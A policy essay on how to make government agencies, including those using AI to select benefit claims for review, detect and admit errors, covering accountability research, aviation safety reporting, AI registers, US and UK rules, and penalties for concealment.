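In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals proved correct, and how the results differed between groups. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The minister gave none of the rates, but listed the department's anti-fraud work and said that benefit fraud had fallen from a peak of 3.0 per cent to 2.2 per cent.

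That reply did not rule out using AI to choose claims for review. In November the department told Parliament it was running a live test of a model that does this. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that staff would make all the decisions, and that there were concerns about bias, transparency and stress for claimants.

A live test is a good way to produce an error profile for this model, so it is too early to treat the lack of one as a sign of concealment. The department could mix 5,000 randomly chosen claims in with the ones the model selects, without telling staff which are which. If staff found overpayments in 30 per cent of the model's choices and 10 per cent of the random ones, the model would be helping them find errors. The random claims would also show how often the model overlooks people who are being underpaid. A second official could then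 re-examine a sample of the claims that staff had cut or stopped, and count how many of those decisions were wrong. The department has been reviewing several hundred thousand claims a year, so the extra work would be small.

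## Accountability rules that do not reward concealment

Counting errors does little good if officials lose their careers for admitting them, because the way overseers treat one error affects whether officials tell them about later ones. In Australia, an official withheld from the Ombudsman legal advice about Robodebt, apparently because she feared blame for debts that were already in the newspapers.

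### Judging the decision or the result

Overseers can judge an official by the outcome of a decision or by the process that led to it. Suppose a magistrate releases a man who, on all the evidence available to her, has a 3 per cent chance of committing violence, and he attacks someone. She failed by the first standard, but she may have done well by the second if she read the file, weighed the right facts and gave honest reasons. Her superiors can judge the process in the same way when a magistrate jails a similar man, although nobody will ever know how he would have behaved if released.

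This makes process accountability attractive where some errors are hidden. Overseers can punish bad outcomes only when they see them, but they can review how an official decided a claim just as easily whether she refused it or paid it.

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, reviews experiments on accountability. Telling people that they would have to justify themselves often failed to improve their judgement. They thought harder and more self-critically mainly when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would answer to an audience whose views they did not know. It also helped if the audience was well informed, wanted accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared more about how people reached a judgement than about a particular result. People who knew what the audience wanted tended to shift their views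 towards the audience's, and people who had already committed to a position tended to look for arguments to defend it.

Robodebt's officials worked under nearly the opposite conditions. They knew ministers wanted savings, and the Ombudsman questioned them two years after they had let the scheme proceed. An agency commits itself when it writes a rule or sets a threshold, so overseers who want careful thought should ask for its reasons before the software goes live.

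In one experiment, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw had business students divide a marketing budget between two beers after an earlier investment had gone badly. Students who expected to be judged on how they decided put less new money into the failing beer than students who expected to be judged on results. A department deciding whether to extend a troubled scheme faces a similar choice, with much more at stake.

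Later experiments were less favourable to process accountability. Bart de Langhe and colleagues found in 2011 that it improved judgements in simple tasks, but gave no advantage when the right answer depended on how several pieces of evidence combined. In 2017 Welton Chang, Tetlock and others reported on a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time, but the second group shared more useful knowledge with others. Answering for both preserved some of each benefit.

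The forecasters eventually learned whether each event had happened, but a benefit agency seldom learns whether its refusals were right. Judging officials by outcomes is therefore risky unless overseers count wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals equally well.

### Box-ticking

Process accountability can turn into filling in forms. *Legal Accountability in the Service-Based Welfare State* (Noonan, Sabel and Simon, 2008) describes an American law that requires judges to determine whether child welfare agencies are making "reasonable efforts" to reunite families. A 1989 study found that judges had made no such determination in 44 per cent of cases. Most judges lacked the knowledge, time or inclination to look closely, and some accepted poor efforts as reasonable because the agency had nothing better to offer.

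More procedure can also make government harder to oversee. Caputo argues that American courts began checking whether agencies had followed procedures because judges could not easily check whether the decisions were right, and that agencies responded with defensive documentation. Regulators took three years to change one number in the air quality standard for fine particles, and they processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble to do it. Some of that work may have improved the standard, but few citizens could use the record to judge it.

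Alabama and Utah tried a more searching review of child welfare cases, called the Quality Service Review. Reviewers look at how staff handled individual families, and the agency uses the findings to reconsider its own standards as well as to check compliance. Noonan and colleagues consider this approach promising but admit that their evidence of better results is only impressionistic. In a benefit agency, a reviewer with a checklist would ask whether the caseworker sent the letter, while a better reviewer would also ask whether the caseworker had any reason to think the claimant received it.

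### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly survived the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had a reason not to confess mistakes to an agency that can suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead since 1976.

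NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report, and the FAA may not use the report to punish the person who sent it. The FAA can still put a violation on the pilot's record if it learns of it another way, but it will waive the fine or suspension when the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the past five years. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or incompetence.

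NASA has received more than two million reports, but we can't tell from that total how many pilots would have reported without the protection. Denmark provides a better comparison. After a 2001 law made reports confidential and protected the people who sent them from punishment, reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The same law made it an offence not to report, so the protection may not explain the whole increase. More reports also don't prove that flying became safer, and nobody can calculate an error rate from reports that people choose to send.

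An uncorrected mistake may kill a pilot, so pilots have a reason to report errors that benefit caseworkers lack. A wrongful refusal of benefits also leaves a household short of money, whereas a near miss in the air usually leaves nobody to compensate. A reporting scheme for benefits should therefore conceal who reported an error but record which claimants it hurt.

Somebody also has to read the reports as a set. Protection from punishment would not have helped the New Zealand employee who asked about the missing heating payments, or Sandra Palmen in the Netherlands, because both spoke up and their employers did not act. An outside body that received copies of such warnings and could publish alerts might have helped.

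### Redress and named responsibility

A woman who lost part of her wages to a false fraud finding gains little if the agency receives more reports next year. She is owed her money, and she may fairly want to know who was responsible. Busuioc includes redress for the people harmed among the consequences that accountability requires, so a system that only helps an agency learn is incomplete.

Governments can give these tasks to different bodies. The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) explain that a British public inquiry investigates what happened but cannot determine civil or criminal liability or award damages. This separation makes it easier for witnesses to speak, but it can also hinder prosecutions, as it did after Robodebt. The separation is rarely complete. Evidence from the Robodebt Royal Commission, for example, helped claimants reopen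 their case.

Governments can compensate people without proof of fault. New Zealand has done this for accidental injuries since 1974. Injured people there generally give up the right to sue for compensatory damages, and other bodies handle professional discipline. A benefit agency could repay everyone harmed by a faulty rule, with interest and expenses, before finding out who wrote it. In Michigan, by contrast, the claimants who sued over MiDAS spent seven years on their case for damages.

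An agency could record in advance who approved each rule, threshold and reviewer's workload, so that it can name those responsible without frightening the people who report errors. A clerk who reports a mistake would stay anonymous, while the manager who made the design decision would already be on record. Discipline could follow the limits used in aviation. Officials would face no penalty for honest mistakes they report promptly, but they would be penalized for lying, falsifying records or knowingly continuing an unlawful practice. Some cases would still be difficult, such as when a manager reports a decision that was honest but reckless.

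### What a public register can leave out

Publishing more information doesn't necessarily make errors easier to find. In *What Happens When Transparency Meets Blame-Avoidance?* (2007), Christopher Hood argued that if officials want to avoid blame, a transparency rule may achieve nothing, have unwanted side effects, or even make government less open. For example, officials who expect outsiders to read their emails may discuss awkward subjects by phone.

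In November 2025 Canada published its first federal register of AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) studied all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. The entries described what the systems could do and how they would save time, but rarely explained how staff were trained, how officials used the results or how uncertain those results were. Nearly a quarter did not specify the system's data.

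The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool flags travellers and goods as high-risk. It draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register, yet its entry has almost no information on how officers check the matches. A wrongly flagged traveller could learn that the tool exists, but not whether an officer has to act on the flag.

Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process visa applications, does not appear under that name. It may appear under another name, or officials may not regard it as AI. Canada also requires departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish the results. But Das and colleagues cite a separate count in which only 4 per cent of 303 tools had a published assessment.

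These omissions don't prove that agencies were avoiding blame. The study examined the register's text, not how the systems work in practice, and the form may not have had questions about the missing details. About 86 per cent of the systems are for government employees, and many only search or summarise documents. An error profile matters far more for the border tool than for software that transcribes meetings. For systems that affect people directly, the form could include questions about how many decisions each system influences, how often each kind of error occurs, who approved the design and how to challenge a result.

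### American rules on high-impact AI

The White House budget office told federal agencies in April 2025 to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI. The National Law Review describes high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or similar interests. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, provide human oversight and let people appeal. An agency can waive a requirement but must report the waiver and disclose it publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

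Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems. FedScoop contacted 28 of them around the deadline. Some, including the departments of Labor and Veterans Affairs, had met the requirements. Others had reclassified systems or still had work to do, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline. Reclassifying a system may correct an honest mistake, but it could also let an agency escape the rules by arguing, for example, that a score merely informs a caseworker and is not a principal basis for the decision.

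The *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also requires agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI. By April 2026 they had listed 3,611 uses and classed 445 of them, about one in eight, as high-impact.

Of the policies discussed here, these rules have the best chance of exposing wrongful refusals, because they require agencies to look for harm even if nobody has complained. Testing before launch can reveal both kinds of error, but outsiders can use the results only if agencies publish them.

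The rules also have large gaps. They apply only to federal agencies, but states run unemployment insurance and food assistance. The federal definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so even a federal agency could run a system like MiDAS or Robodebt without being covered.

### Britain's duty of candour

Britain is close to making it a crime for officials to obstruct inquiries by withholding the truth. The bill is known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 stadium disaster in which 97 Liverpool football fans died. The police covered up their own mistakes and blamed the fans. Lawless (2026) reports in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* that the House of Commons passed the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026. UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026) shows that it had completed its committee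 stage in the House of Lords by 26 November but was not yet law. ExecProsec's campaign page, *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law*, gives 7 December as the expected date of a further vote.

The duty applies to public inquiries and coroners' investigations. Officials must come forward if they have relevant information, and must point out important evidence and correct errors when an inquiry directs them to assist. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly obstructs an inquiry by breaching the duty could go to prison for up to two years. The duty also covers companies contracted directly to provide a public service, if that service had a significant impact on the public. A software supplier could therefore have to explain its errors, though a subcontractor might not.

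The bill would mainly reveal the causes of failures that are already visible. Ministers usually decide whether to hold a public inquiry, and they are unlikely to order one into wrongful refusals that nobody has counted. Public Law Project's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026) urged the government to apply the duty to ombudsmen, commissioners and inspectorates from the start, because people can complain to these bodies much earlier. The government plans to extend the duty later to key ombudsman investigations, among others, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*.

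In the Robodebt case, an Australian official withheld a legal warning from an ombudsman. A British official who did the same would not breach the new duty in its initial form. Even if the duty is later extended, such a warning might stay hidden, because it is legal advice and the duty exempts legally privileged information.

The bill would separately make it an offence to mislead the public. JUSTICE's *The Public Office (Accountability) Bill* objects that prosecutors would have to prove actual harm. That could be especially difficult when errors are scattered. If a department publishes false figures about its refusals, it may be impossible to show which claimants would have appealed if they had seen the correct ones.

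### The case for stricter liability

Some critics think agencies need firmer consequences rather than more protection. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, written for the libertarian Reason Foundation, calls for clear rules, human oversight and enforceable accountability, including for software that agencies buy. Sill's examples include a system that wrongly marks a benefit application as suspicious and delays the payment. Because that kind of error is hidden, stricter accountability need not mean more pressure on agencies to prevent wrongful payments.

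A stronger version would be strict liability, under which an agency pays for the harm its system causes even if nobody was careless. A claimant would have to show that the system wrongly refused her, but not that a programmer, manager or contractor was at fault. Strict liability is compatible with protecting staff who report errors, because they can keep their jobs while the agency pays.

The results of court cases also support strict accountability. Lawsuits helped to end Robodebt after the Ombudsman failed to, and led Michigan to stop collecting its automated fraud debts during its review. Even the reviews in Alabama and Utah began with court orders. None of the harmful benefit schemes described earlier ended because staff could report mistakes in confidence.

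But courts can decide only the cases that reach them, and they don't always side with the people harmed, as Dutch parents found. An agency that loses a case can also limit the damage by cancelling only the debt in that case, as Australian officials did.

### When strictness drives errors out of sight

Suppose a new system will wrongly charge 10,000 people $1,000 each, and the agency will have to pay $10 million if this comes out. A test costing $3 million would prevent the error. If outsiders have a 20 per cent chance of discovering it, an agency that cares only about money expects to lose $2 million and skips the test. Doubling its liability to $20 million raises the expected loss to $4 million, so the agency pays for the test.

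Now suppose the agency did not test, and an employee finds the error after launch. If the liability is $10 million, admitting the error costs $10 million and hiding it costs $2 million on average, so hiding it saves $8 million. If the liability is $20 million, the saving rises to $16 million. The stricter rule makes the agency more careful before launch, but it also increases the temptation to hide any error found later.

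A separate penalty for concealment can remove that temptation. Let L be what the agency owes, q the chance that outsiders discover the error, and P the extra penalty if they find that the agency knew and hid it. Admitting the error costs L, and hiding it costs q × (L + P) on average. Admitting it is cheaper when:

P > L × (1 − q) / q

| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed when the agency owes $10 million |
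|---|---|
| 20% | more than $40 million |
| 50% | more than $10 million |
| 80% | more than $2.5 million |

A moderate penalty is enough when errors are more likely to be found. Randomly re-examining refusals, for example, would raise the chance of finding errors without relying on anyone to confess. An agency that expects its staff to find the error, and knows it will have to admit the mistake, has a good reason to spend $3 million on the test even without doubled liability.

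The same reasoning applies to officials' careers, although the risks there can't be measured exactly. An official who hides a mistake avoids certain trouble now at the risk of worse trouble later. Voters sometimes think better of a leader who accepts blame, but a benefit manager can't count on the same from a disciplinary board. Strictness is therefore most useful before an agency commits to a design, or where outsiders will find the errors anyway. It is most likely to encourage concealment when the only people who know about an error would suffer for disclosing it.

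A penalty for hiding known errors also gives officials a reason to avoid learning about errors. The consultants' undelivered report on Robodebt may be an example. To prevent this, legislators could require agencies to look for errors, give outside auditors access to the files, and treat a refusal to receive bad news as concealment.
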